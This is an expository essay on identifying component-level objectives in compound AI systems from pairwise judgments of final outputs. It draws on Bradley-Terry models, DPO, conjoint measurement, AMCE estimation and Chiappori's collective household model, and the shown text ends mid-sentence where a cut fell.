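# Can the objectives of a system's components be recovered from preferences over its final outputs?

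## What it means to recover a component's objective from judgments of the whole

A compound AI system passes work through several models or tools before anything reaches the user. ChatGPT, for example, joins a language model to an image generator, a web browser and other parts. Each part is a component, which takes inputs and passes on an output. An intermediate output goes to another component, and the final output goes to the user. People mostly judge only the final output, and they mostly do so by comparison, because stating a preference is easier than giving a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

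But developers improve such a system by changing its components, and each component they train needs its own objective. Comparisons of the finished product sometimes determine that objective. In other cases, several quite different objectives fit the comparisons equally well, and collecting more comparisons does not rule any of them out.

In a system with two components, a retriever might pick sources for a question and a writer might turn the question and sources into a report. Readers make pairwise judgments by comparing two finished reports on the same question and saying which they prefer. They never see the sources as the retriever delivered them. If a reader prefers one report, the retriever may have found better sources for it, the writing may have been good even though the sources were ordinary, or the sources may have happened to suit this particular writer.

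*Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can directly compare two intermediate outputs in a compound AI system, because the value of one component's output depends on the other components. That is a little strong, since a librarian could rank two lists of sources. But the ranking would be a different kind of data, and it might not match how well the system's writer component can use each list.

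### From choices to utilities

The usual way to infer utilities from choices is the random-utility model, which Daniel McFadden built into a working method for economics in the 1970s. In the model, as the background paper on the Nobel Prize (2018) website describes it, a person chooses the option with the highest utility. Each option's utility is v + e, where v is common to everyone with the same observed attributes and e is particular to the person. The analyst sees the choice but not e or the utility. McFadden treated the person's choice as deterministic and used randomness to represent what the analyst does not know, whereas psychologists in the line of Thurstone and Luce treated choice itself as probabilistic.

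To get a formula, the analyst has to assume something about e. If the e terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the probability of choosing option i is exp(s·v_i) divided by the sum of exp(s·v_j) over all the options. The number s is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. With two options a and b, and with U standing for s·v, this reduces to

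P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b)))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper, though *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zermelo in 1929. When a and b are final outputs, U is their system-level utility, the number the model assigns to each output to explain the judgments.

Two reports of equal utility each win half the time. If their utilities differ by 1, the better report wins about 73 percent of the judgments. A gap of 2 raises this to about 88 percent, and a gap of 3 to about 95 percent. The formula can also be inverted to calculate the gap from the preference, as the log-odds log(P/(1 − P)). If 73 percent of readers prefer report a to report b, the utility of a is about 1 higher.

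### What comparisons leave open

The formula uses only the difference between two reports' utilities. Adding 5 to the utility of every report on a question changes none of the probabilities, so readers' judgments can't reveal whether it was added. The amount can differ from one question to the next, because readers only compare reports on the same question. According to Fang and colleagues, analysts commonly settle the matter by convention, making the utilities sum to zero or setting the utility of one chosen option to zero.

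The constant doesn't affect which of two reports on the same question is chosen, but it matters when someone pools reports on many questions and keeps the best. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* with reward models, which are networks that score responses to a prompt. They pooled the responses to 378 prompts and kept the top 30 percent by score. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The subtraction replaced between 23 and 50 percent of the selected responses. For all six reward models in the main analysis, it lowered the selection's average helpfulness rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

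Three of those six models had learned from pairwise preferences, which cannot have determined the constants. The useful differences between prompts presumably came from how a network generalizes across prompts, a lucky side effect that can't be relied on. Ratings are a more reliable source. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models to match each prompt's average rating, the selected set was 0.118 points better than without that target, although the models trained without it ranked responses within a prompt slightly more accurately.

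The scale of utility is also undetermined. Doubling every v and the spread of the noise leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This is easy to miss because the logit formula fixes the spread of the noise in advance, so a gap of 1 is measured in units set by the assumed noise. An analyst who instead assumes that the difference of the two noise terms is standard normal would infer a gap of about 0.62 from the same 73 percent.

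Unlike the scale of the noise, its shape is an assumption that data can contradict. Suppose a beats b in 73.1 percent of judgments and b beats c equally often. The logistic curve then predicts that a beats c 88.1 percent of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89.1 percent. A few hundred judgments would be too few to tell the two curves apart, though unlimited judgments would be enough.

Noise in readers' judgments also helps. If readers always chose the better report, a gap of 1 and a gap of 100 would produce identical judgments, and only the ranking could be recovered.

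Two further limits depend on which comparisons readers make. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that utilities share a common zero only among items linked by a chain of comparisons. If readers compare reports built on journal articles only with each other, and do the same for reports built on news stories, their judgments don't determine the gap in utility between the two groups. When utility is a weighted sum of features, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that comparisons determine only the weights, or combinations of weights, that affect the difference in utility between the items compared. If the retriever always returns the same sources for both reports in a pair, the judgments contain no information about sources.

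### Preference training uses the same model

Most training of language models on human preferences uses this choice model. In the standard pipeline, developers collect prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and fit a reward model r that makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this step as ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high r, subject to a penalty of strength β for drifting from a fixed reference model.

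Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. Under the penalty, the best language model gives response z to prompt x with probability π(z|x) = π_ref(z|x)·exp(r(x,z)/β)/Z(x), where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,z) = β·log(π(z|x)/π_ref(z|x)) + β·log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine it, and it cancels from the formula. Developers can therefore replace the utility in the formula with the log-ratio term and train the language model directly on the judgments.

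Here too, only a difference remains after the cancellation. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the preferred response can become more probable relative to the other while both become less probable.

### Identification, and what more data cannot fix

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) counts well over two dozen terms that econometricians use for these situations and traces them to a single idea. A quantity is *identified* if the model's assumptions, together with everything that unlimited data of a given type could reveal, leave only one possible value for it. For pairwise judgments, unlimited data would reveal the exact probability that readers prefer each report to each other one. The utility gap between two reports that readers compare is identified, since it equals the log-odds that they prefer one to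 the other.

- Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they predict exactly the same data. Utilities of 2 and 1 for a pair of reports are observationally equivalent to utilities of 7 and 6.
- A quantity is *partially identified* if the data narrow it to a set of values without reaching a single one. In an example of Lewbel's, the data cover only what people spend on food; if that is 30 percent of the budget on average, the share for clothing lies somewhere between 0 and 70 percent.
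- A quantity is *generically identified* if the only exceptions form a set of measure zero, one that a random draw would hit with probability zero. The slope of a supply curve follows from the way price and quantity respond to buyers' income, unless income has an effect of exactly zero on demand.
- A *normalization* is a convention that fixes what the data cannot, such as giving one reference report a utility of zero.

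Lewbel cautions that a normalization is harmless only if it changes nothing of interest. If an analyst wants to know how many dollars people would pay for a product, setting the scale of utility arbitrarily would give a wrong answer, because the answer depends on that scale. The retriever's operator faces this problem when deciding whether to use a better database that costs two dollars a query. The operator can't put a dollar value on a gap of 1 in reader preference without a judgment in which someone weighs quality against money.

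*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) observes that many reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data, and studies which later uses of the reward this ambiguity harms. That seems the right way to frame the problem, because the constant for each question doesn't affect a writer learning which report to produce for a given question, but it does distort selection across questions.

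More data would not solve these problems. If 73 of 100 readers prefer report a, the usual 95 percent interval for the utility gap runs from about 0.6 to 1.5. If 7,300 of 10,000 prefer it, the interval narrows to between 0.95 and 1.04, but the constant remains just as undetermined.

Even a preference that unlimited data would determine may not be recoverable from any finite experiment. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) gives the example of a subject who always chooses the larger of two numbers and is asked only about fractions strictly between 0 and 1. If the preference is assumed to be continuous, the answers to all such pairs imply that the subject ranks 1 at least as high as 0. But after any finite number of answers, some continuous preference fits them all and ranks 0 above 1. Assuming more structure, for instance that more of a good thing is never worse,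 solves this problem. Chambers and colleagues also find that utilities are harder to recover than preferences. Under their conditions, every preference that fits the growing data converges to the true one, but utilities that fit the data must be chosen carefully to converge.

### When no utility fits

So far the judgments have come from some utility. They need not. Say report a is more accurate than b, b is better organized than c, and c is much shorter than a. If readers attend to whichever difference stands out in the pair before them, most may prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this explanation of cycles, that different attributes dominate different comparisons. No assignment of numbers can reproduce one, because a's number would have to exceed itself. (Pooling readers who differ among themselves can produce the same pattern.)

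Wills and colleagues give an exact test that adds three log-odds for a triple of outputs: a over b, b over c, and c over a. If each is a difference of utilities, the sum is U(a) − U(b) + U(b) − U(c) + U(c) − U(a), which is zero. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a utility exists if the sum is zero for practically all triples. Their measure of failure, the triangle-curl, is the average of the squared sum over random triples.

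Preferences can fail the test even when they contain no cycle. Suppose readers prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each 73 percent of the time. The order is consistent, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of the required 0. Under Bradley-Terry, a would have to beat c 88 percent of the time. The model is very restrictive. Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 separate preference probabilities among n options but only n − 1 free utilities, so for ten reports, nine utilities have to reproduce 45 probabilities.

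Wills and colleagues split the excess loss of DPO into a part that shrinks as the network grows and a part that depends only on the triangle-curl. If the preference probabilities and the model's predictions both stay away from 0 and 1, a nonzero triangle-curl keeps the excess loss above a positive minimum, however large the network is. The test is not yet practical because it needs the true preference probabilities, and Wills and colleagues leave an estimator for real data to future work.

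Developers who fit the model anyway still get numerical estimates. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The estimated "utility" therefore depends partly on who compared which pairs.

The fitted model can also get a majority backwards. Suppose 55 percent of readers prefer a to b, 95 percent prefer b to c, and 60 percent prefer a to c, with all three pairs compared equally often. The majority in each pair agrees with the order a, b, c. But b wins more comparisons in total than a because it beats c so often, so the fitted model ranks b first and predicts that 59 percent of readers prefer b to a, when only 45 percent do. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves the related result that when judges compare with limited attention, the fitted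 model can reverse the ranking they would reach after deliberation.

### Part-worth and local value

Suppose the judgments fit a utility, and developers know it for every possible report, up to the constant for each question. Asking what the retriever should optimize could then reasonably mean two things.

One answer is the retriever's *part-worth*, the amount its output adds to system-level utility, if that amount can be separated from what the other components add. If the utility of a report is the value of its sources plus the value of its prose, the part-worth is the value of the sources. The other answer is *local value*, the expected system-level utility of the retriever's output when the rest of the system runs as it does now. The local value of a set of sources can be estimated by giving it to the system's current writer many times and averaging the utility of the resulting reports.

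A retriever's objective and preferences over the final output can rank sources in opposite orders, even when the components' contributions add up. For example, a retriever might choose between journal articles and encyclopedia entries. The journal articles are richer, but the present writer turns them into turgid prose, so judges of the final output may prefer the encyclopedia entries. An improved writer would write equally well from either, and the journal articles would then produce the better output.

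| Sources | Part-worth | Prose, present writer | Local value now | Prose, improved writer | Local value after the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Today about 62 percent of readers prefer the report based on the encyclopedia. After the writer improves, 73 percent prefer the one based on journal articles, even though the part-worths are unchanged.

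If the writer is going to stay as it is, the retriever should pursue local value, since the part-worths would lead it to sources that make today's reports worse. If developers mean to train both components, training the retriever on local value can keep them from reaching the better combination, because the retriever learns to choose encyclopedia entries and the writer is never trained on journal articles. Wang and colleagues' remark that a component's evaluation depends on the other components is true of local value but not of part-worths.

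Local value also differs from win rate. Suppose one set of sources always yields a report of utility 0, and another yields a report of utility 5 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The second set has the higher local value (0.5 against 0), but readers comparing one report from each set prefer the first set's report about 55 percent of the time.

The two objectives also differ in what it takes to recover them. Once the developers know the utility of finished reports, they can recover local value without further judgments. They give the writer chosen sets of sources and average the utilities of the resulting reports. Each utility includes an unknown constant, but it is the same for every report on a question, so it cancels when the developers compare sets of sources for that question.

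Part-worths are harder to recover. From today's judgments in the table, we can infer only that the journal report trails by 0.5. Its sources could be better by 1 and its prose worse by 1.5, or its sources could be worse by 0.5 and its prose equally good, or the two differences could be any other pair that sums to -0.5. These possibilities are observationally equivalent as long as each set of sources appears only with its own prose. To separate the two contributions, readers would have to compare reports that pair the same sources with different prose and the same prose with different sources. Even then, the separation works only if the contributions add.

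## Two components whose contributions add up or interact

Suppose the retriever can deliver source set A or source set B, and the writer can use a plain or a technical style, so four reports on a question are possible. Let their system-level utilities be as follows.

| | Plain | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Sources A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sources B | 1 | 1.5 |

The developers want to recover from readers' judgments how much the sources and the style each contribute.

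### When the contributions add

In this table, B is worth 1 more than A in either style, and the technical style is worth 0.5 more than the plain one with either set of sources. The utility of a report is therefore a sum, f(source) + g(style), and f and g are the part-worths. With unlimited judgments on all six pairs, the developers would find:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Log-odds |
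|---|---|---|
| (B, plain) over (A, plain) | 73% | 1 |
| (B, technical) over (A, technical) | 73% | 1 |
| (A, technical) over (A, plain) | 62% | 0.5 |
| (B, technical) over (B, plain) | 62% | 0.5 |
| (B, plain) over (A, technical) | 62% | 0.5 |
| (B, technical) over (A, plain) | 82% | 1.5 |

When both reports have the same style, g cancels and the log-odds equal f(B) − f(A), which is 1. When both have the same sources, f cancels and the log-odds equal g(technical) − g(plain), which is 0.5. These comparisons determine each part-worth up to an additive constant, which the developers can fix by setting f(A) and g(plain) to zero.

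If the developers already knew that the contributions add, two comparisons would be enough, one that changes only the sources and one that changes only the style. The other comparisons test whether the contributions add. The sharpest test is whether B beats A equally often in both styles. This test doesn't depend on the logistic curve, because equal percentages imply equal gaps in utility under any noise curve that rises throughout, provided the noise is the same in both styles.

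### When the sources and the style change together

Now suppose the writer turns technical whenever it receives B and stays plain whenever it receives A. Readers then only ever compare (A, plain) with (B, technical), and 82 percent prefer the latter. The log-odds give

[f(B) − f(A)] + [g(technical) − g(plain)] = 1.5

and nothing else, just as with the journal articles and encyclopedia entries. The sources may contribute 1 and the style 0.5, or the sources nothing and the style 1.5, or the sources 2 and the style −0.5.

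Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, call such contributions "aliased". Their example is a survey experiment in which an otherwise identical news article featured either a Russian or a Mexican immigrant. The experimenters changed the immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so nobody could tell which of the three influenced respondents, or whether they had inferred something else from them, such as education or religion.

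The retriever's local value is still identified. While the writer keeps its habit, delivering B instead of A raises utility by 1.5. But if the developers make the writer always write plainly, B's lead becomes 1 under the true split, 0 under one alternative and 2 under the other.

The developers could ask readers to compare the two reports the system never produces, (B, plain) and (A, technical). The log-odds for this comparison are 0.5, which equals the contribution of the sources minus that of the style. If the contributions are additive, they also sum to 1.5, so the sources contribute 1 and the style contributes 0.5. But suppose (B, technical) gets an extra amount I from how its parts combine. Then contributions of 1 − I/2 from the sources and 0.5 − I/2 from the style fit both comparisons exactly, for any I. To learn I, the developers need readers to compare reports that share a component.

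### When the better source depends on the style

We can change one cell of the original table so that U(B, technical) is −0.5. This could happen if B is full of raw data, which a plain writer summarizes and a technical writer reproduces at length.

| | Plain | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Sources A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sources B | 1 | −0.5 |

B now wins 73 percent of comparisons with A when both reports are plain and 27 percent when both are technical. No part-worths can reproduce this, since f(B) − f(A) would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The size of the *interaction* is the difference between the two leads:

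[U(B, technical) − U(A, technical)] − [U(B, plain) − U(A, plain)] = −1 − 1 = −2.

In the additive table the same calculation gives zero.

The judgments determine a ranking of sources for each style, but no single ranking across styles, however good the data. A retriever that knows the style before it searches has a definite objective, which is to deliver B to a plain writer and A to a technical one. If it doesn't know the style, it can only use B's average lead in local value, which depends on the mix of styles. When a share q of reports is technical, regardless of the sources, that lead is (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q. B is ahead by 0.6 if a fifth of the reports are technical, level if half are, and behind by 0.6 if four fifths are.

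As with the journal articles, improving one component at a time can miss the best combination. Switching either component alone from (A, technical) lowers utility below 0.5, although (B, plain) has a utility of 1. In the additive table, improving one component at a time always leads to the best combination.

Many interactions are milder. If U(B, technical) were 1.2, B would win 73 percent of the plain comparisons and 67 percent of the technical ones. The retriever should choose B in both styles, but the benefit of choosing B would depend on the style, which matters if B costs more. Someone who knew only the ranking of the four reports could not detect this interaction, because the additive table ranks them in the same order.

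### What a ranking alone can establish

The theory of conjoint measurement gives conditions under which a ranking of combinations can be explained by adding up the part-worths of their components. Gérard Debreu developed one version in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed a more general one in 1964. The conditions are called *cancellation conditions* because terms common to both sides of a comparison drop out.

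Single cancellation requires that if B beats A in one style, it does so in every style, and likewise for styles across sources. The table with −0.5 fails it. But a ranking can pass this test and still have no additive explanation. Take three sets of sources and three styles, with the nine reports ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | Plain | Technical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources A | 1 | 2 | 6 |
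| Sources B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Sources C | 5 | 8 | 9 |

C beats B and B beats A in every column, and the styles keep the same order in every row, but no part-worths can produce this ranking. (B, plain) ranks above (A, technical), so moving from A to B would have to be worth more than moving from plain to technical. (C, technical) ranks above (B, narrative), so moving from B to C would have to be worth more than moving from technical to narrative. Together, these imply that moving from A to C is worth more than moving from plain to narrative, so (C, plain) should rank above (A, narrative). Instead, it ranks just below. Double cancellation is the condition that rules out such contradictions.

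A ranking that passes these tests can also reveal the relative sizes of differences in value. Luce and Tukey add two technical assumptions, that any change in one component can be exactly offset by some change in the other, and that no difference is infinitely large compared with another. The part-worths then exist, and they are unique except for a constant in each component and a unit of measurement common to both. As if measuring with a ruler, we take a small improvement in style as the unit, find the change in sources that exactly offsets it, then find the next change in sources that offsets it again, and count the steps. The person's rankings can then show that one improvement is worth twice another, even if the person never says *how much* better one report is.

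With three or more components that all matter, Debreu needed only a form of independence to show that a continuous preference has an additive utility. The ranking of option combinations for any subset of components must not depend on where the other components are fixed. For example, with a retriever, a planner and a writer, the ranking of retriever-planner pairs must stay the same whatever the writer does, not just the ranking of each component's own options.

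Real components offer a limited number of options, so a ranking of outputs usually fits a range of part-worths. For example, the order of the four reports in the additive table fits any positive contributions of sources and style, as long as sources contribute more. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite set of options still determines the part-worths up to constants and scale.

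Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, look for conclusions that hold in every additive utility that fits a person's stated preferences. In their example, someone is renting an office. Write c for the value of a 15-minute commute instead of 50 minutes, g for a gym, s for 400 square metres instead of 200, and m for a rent of 5,000 instead of 12,000. The person states three preferences between offices, which amount to c + s ≥ g + m, m ≥ g + s, and g + s ≥ c. Substituting the second into the first gives c + s ≥ 2g + s, so the shorter commute is worth at least twice as much as the gym in every additive utility that fits. The shorter commute is worth more than the extra space in some of these utilities but not in others. The part-worths are therefore only partially identified, which is enough for some decisions.

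With noisy judgments, whose log-odds measure gaps directly, two sources and two styles suffice where a ranking would need a fine gradation of both.

### Conjoint analysis and the average effect of a component

Conjoint analysis shares a name and origins with this theory, but it is a survey method. Marketing researchers have used it since the early 1970s to estimate how much each feature of a product contributes to its appeal. They show people hypothetical products that combine several features and ask them to choose between the products or rate them. The features are visible, unlike the sources inside a finished report, and the researchers decide how to combine them, so they can avoid aliasing.

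As Hainmueller and colleagues describe it, the usual practice was to show a small, systematically selected set of combinations and fit a model of how people decide, often one with no interactions. They propose drawing the features at random instead and estimating an average that needs no such model. Their *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, is the change in the probability that someone chooses an option when one feature changes, averaged over everything else. For the sources it would be

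AMCE = E[Y(B, S, O) − Y(A, S, O)],

where Y is 1 if the reader chooses the report and 0 otherwise, S is the style drawn from a stated mix, and O is the competing report. No reader judges the same report with both A and B in identical circumstances, but random assignment makes the reports with B comparable on average to those with A. When the features vary independently, the AMCE equals the share of B reports that readers choose minus the share of A reports that they choose. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this step: earlier questions don't affect later answers, the order of the two options doesn't matter, and the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown those features.

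For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, for a total of 256,302 evaluated proposals. The eight possible proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or technology firms were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. Respondents chose about 56 percent of the proposals that put safety first and 44 percent of those that put innovation first, an AMCE of 12 percentage points. The other two features had effects about a quarter as large.

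Lundgren and Tallberg also checked whether the effects add. They estimated the interactions between pairs of features at 1.3, −0.4 and 0.7 percentage points, none statistically distinguishable from zero. When they also included a three-way interaction, the estimate for the interaction between safety and government was 2.3 points, which was statistically significant at the usual threshold. So an additive model is a good approximation for these proposals, at least to choice probabilities.

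The evidence supported the assumption about earlier questions less well. The survey had three blocks, on the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. The preference for government over firms was 4.0 points stronger when a block came second than when it came first, and 2.9 points stronger when it came third. These shifts are as large as the average effect, which suggests that people had little preference between the two until they had answered a few questions. The safety effect did not clearly change with block order.

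The usual criticism of the AMCE is that an average can hide interactions (*Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification*, 2023). In the running example, suppose all four reports are equally common, both as the report in question and as its competitor. With the additive utilities, changing A to B raises a report's chance of being chosen by 23 points in either style, so the AMCE is 23 points. With the interacting utilities, the same change raises the chance by 23 points for plain reports and lowers it by 23 points for technical ones. These effects cancel, so the AMCE is zero, even though the choice of sources matters as much as with the additive utilities. If a fifth of all reports were technical, the AMCE would be about +14 points, and if four fifths were, it would be about −14.

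Hainmueller and colleagues note that this dependence lets researchers pick weights that exaggerate the effect they want, and they recommend weighting all combinations equally unless there is a strong reason to do otherwise. For a retriever there usually is a strong reason, because the relevant mix is the one the writer actually produces. With that mix, the AMCE is similar to local value, but it averages chances of winning instead of utilities, so it also depends on the competing outputs.

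The criticism applies to reporting only the average. A randomized design with enough data also identifies interactions. Hainmueller and colleagues measure an interaction as the difference between a feature's AMCE at two levels of another feature, which is −45 points in the interacting example. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) includes interactions in the choice model, which has a term for each feature, a term for each pair of features, and a constant for any general preference for the left-hand option.

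Interactions are hard to estimate in practice because there are so many of them. In one of Hainmueller and colleagues' experiments, 311 people compared hypothetical presidential candidates described by eight attributes. Six attributes had six possible values and two had two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates. An additive model needs 32 numbers. Including every interaction between two attributes adds another 436, and the experiment collected only 1,733 comparisons. Researchers often report averages because their samples are too small to estimate more. That is reasonable, but it gives little reason to believe that the interactions are zero.

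### Complementarity or correlated tastes

In a conjoint experiment the researcher chooses the combinations. When people choose their own, a combination may be popular because its parts work well together, or because the people who like one part happen to like the other.

Matthew Gentzkow faced this problem in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarity* (2007), a study of print and online newspapers. In the data, each person chooses neither edition, print only, online only, or both. Gentzkow's interaction term is the same double difference as above, and it measures how much more the print edition is worth to someone who also reads the online one. If it is positive, the editions are complements, and making one more attractive increases demand for the other. If it is negative, they are substitutes.

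Correlated tastes can look like complementarity. Suppose half of a city's residents love news and read each edition with probability 0.8 on any given day, while the rest read each with probability 0.2. Reading one edition has no effect on the value of the other. A survey would find that 34 percent of residents read both, 34 percent read neither, and 16 percent read each edition alone. The percentages would be the same in a city where everyone has the same tastes, with the usual logit noise, if each edition alone has a utility of −0.75 relative to reading nothing, and reading both has a utility equal to the sum of the two plus 1.5. A survey of a single day, however large, therefore cannot distinguish a city with no complementarity from one with a great deal of it.

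Gentzkow uses two kinds of extra variation to distinguish complementarity from correlated tastes. The first relies on an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects the utility of one edition but not the other. Internet access at work makes the online edition easier to read and arguably doesn't affect the utility of the print edition. If such access raises the utility of the online edition by 1, print readership rises from 50 to 58 percent in the city with complementarity and stays at 50 percent in the city with correlated tastes. It would fall if the editions were substitutes.

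The other kind comes from watching the same people repeatedly. In the city with correlated tastes, someone who reads both editions on Monday is probably a news lover and has a 60 percent chance of reading both on Tuesday. In the city where everyone has the same tastes, Monday's reading gives no information about the person, so the chance is 34 percent, as it is for everyone else. Complementarity instead makes each reader tend to read both editions on some days and neither on others.

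Gentzkow's 2006 working paper used data on 16,179 adults in the Washington, DC area between 2000 and 2003, including which papers they had read in the past 24 hours and in the past five weekdays. Without allowing for differences in taste, the print and online editions of the *Washington Post* looked like strong complements, and the website appeared to add $10.5 million a year to the print edition's profits. In the full model, which allowed for these differences, the two editions were substitutes. Removing the website would have increased print readership by 27,000 a day, or 1.5 percent, and its presence cost the print edition about $5.5 million a year.

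Both remedies rest on assumptions that could fail. People with internet access at work may differ in their interest in print for reasons the survey didn't record. The repeated observations help only if a person's day-to-day reasons for reading one edition are unrelated to their reasons for reading the other, but a big news day would lead people to read both. Gentzkow concedes that neither source of variation is an ideal natural experiment, but both suggest substitution, as does a simpler regression that used only the exclusion restriction.

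Later studies face the same difficulty. *Patterns of substitution among newspapers in Norway* (Pires et al., 2025) finds that the vast majority of newspaper pairs are substitutes, although readers' tastes for them may be correlated. *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* (2023) lets the interaction differ from person to person, and variation in demand then gives only a range for the fraction of people who treat two goods as complements.

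For the retriever and writer, the corresponding mistake would be to let users pick their own sources and style, notice that many pick B and technical together, and conclude that the two suit each other. Specialists may simply like both. Randomly assigned comparisons avoid this. If the contributions add for every reader, the share who prefer B to A is the same in both styles, even when readers who value B also value technical prose. (Readers who weigh components differently do cause other problems, because one set of part-worths may describe none of them.)

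The questions can cause the same mistake. Suppose a system writes in a technical style when a question is technical, and B happens to cover technical subjects well. In the system's logs, B will do better in technical reports even if style and sources don't interact. Comparing all four reports on the *same* question rules out this explanation.

### Recording the components and crossing them

Two additions to the data would settle the running example. The first is a record of what each component contributed to each report. Without it, the developers know which report was preferred but not which row of the comparison table the judgment belongs to. The record should include the question and all the sources the retriever delivered, since the writer may have cited only some of them.

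Records don't help if source set B always appears with technical prose, so the developers also have to produce the other combinations on purpose. They give the writer each set of sources, ask for both styles from each, and show readers the four reports. In a running AI system, this means replacing one component's output and running the rest again. Three comparisons identify everything about the four reports except the constant: B against A in plain style, B against A in technical style, and technical against plain with the same sources.

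The number of judgments needed depends on the size of the interaction. An interaction of −2 would be clear after about 50 judgments in each style. Estimating an interaction to within 0.3 either way with 95 percent confidence takes about 430 in each. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With ten sets of sources and ten styles, an additive utility has 18 gaps to estimate, while one with unrestricted interactions has 99. Developers can first estimate the average effects from randomly chosen combinations, then collect more judgments on the interactions most likely to reverse a choice.

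Crossing has limits that the two-by-two table doesn't show. The documents labeled "Sources B" differ from A in length, age, reliability and much else, and those differences are aliased with one another unless the developers vary them as well. Some combinations may also be impossible. In an experiment on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded doctors and research scientists without a college education, and they point out that effects involving those combinations then can't be estimated from the data without further assumptions. Similarly, a writer can't produce a technical report from sources that contain no technical detail. The utility of that report is undefined, and a retriever that serves a technical writer doesn't need that value.

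## Household purchases: recovering each member's preferences from joint spending

Economists face a similar problem with families because expenditure surveys usually record what a household buys but not who consumes it. As a result, economists can miss a poor child in a household that is not poor. In papers published in 1988 and 1992, Pierre-André Chiappori developed the *collective model*, in which household members have their own preferences and make decisions jointly.

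Take a couple, Anna and Ben, with utilities U_A and U_B and a common budget. The model's main assumption is that their decisions are *efficient*: nothing else they could afford would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. As Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, explain, this amounts to the couple maximizing

µ·U_A + (1 − µ)·U_B.

The number µ, called a Pareto weight, reflects Anna's influence and can change with prices, wages and other circumstances. If µ is always 1, Anna decides everything, and the household behaves like a single consumer.

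When each unit of every good goes to only one partner, the couple could reach any efficient outcome by dividing its income according to a *sharing rule* and letting each partner spend their own share as they like. Real couples need not actually divide their income this way.

At best, an economist observes the couple's total demand, meaning how much of each good they buy together at every combination of prices and income. The economist does not observe the two utilities, the sharing rule or each person's consumption. If Anna lived alone, her demand would determine her preferences completely, but the total demand of Anna and Ben as a couple does not.

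### Why joint purchases fit many different couples

Suppose Anna and Ben spend 40 percent of their budget on food and the rest on other things, whatever the prices and their income. If each person devotes a fixed percentage of their own share to food, all of these couples would do the same:

| Anna's share of income | Food in Anna's spending | Food in Ben's spending | Food in joint spending |
|---|---|---|---|
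| 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 33% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 75% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An observer can't distinguish the four couples by their joint spending, even though a rise in food prices would hurt Anna three times as much as Ben in the first couple and a third as much in the second. Observing them at more prices and incomes wouldn't help, because the figure would still be 40 percent.

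The same thing happens if the couple share everything they buy, such as heating and furniture. If we replace Anna's utility with V_A = U_A − εU_B and Ben's with V_B = U_B − εU_A, for a small positive ε, the old utilities are positive combinations of the new ones. For example, U_A = (V_A + εV_B)/(1 − ε²). Any change that improved both new utilities would therefore improve both old ones. So a purchase that was efficient under the old utilities is still efficient under the new ones, and a couple with different preferences can buy exactly the same things. Chiappori and Ekeland use this construction to prove that a continuum of couples fits the same demand.

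Chiappori and Ekeland (2005) show in *Characterizing Group Behavior* that a couple's total demand does not reveal whether they share their goods or use them separately, because any demand that an efficient household could produce is compatible with both.

A couple's joint spending must still satisfy a restriction that Martin Browning and Chiappori derived in 1998. For a single consumer whose income is adjusted to offset price changes, raising the price of tea by a dollar changes purchases of coffee by as much as raising the price of coffee by a dollar changes purchases of tea. A couple can break this symmetry because prices may also change Anna's influence. But her influence is a single number, µ, so the departures from symmetry must follow a single pattern across all goods. Formally, the matrix of price responses is the sum of a matrix that a single consumer could produce and a matrix of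 rank one.

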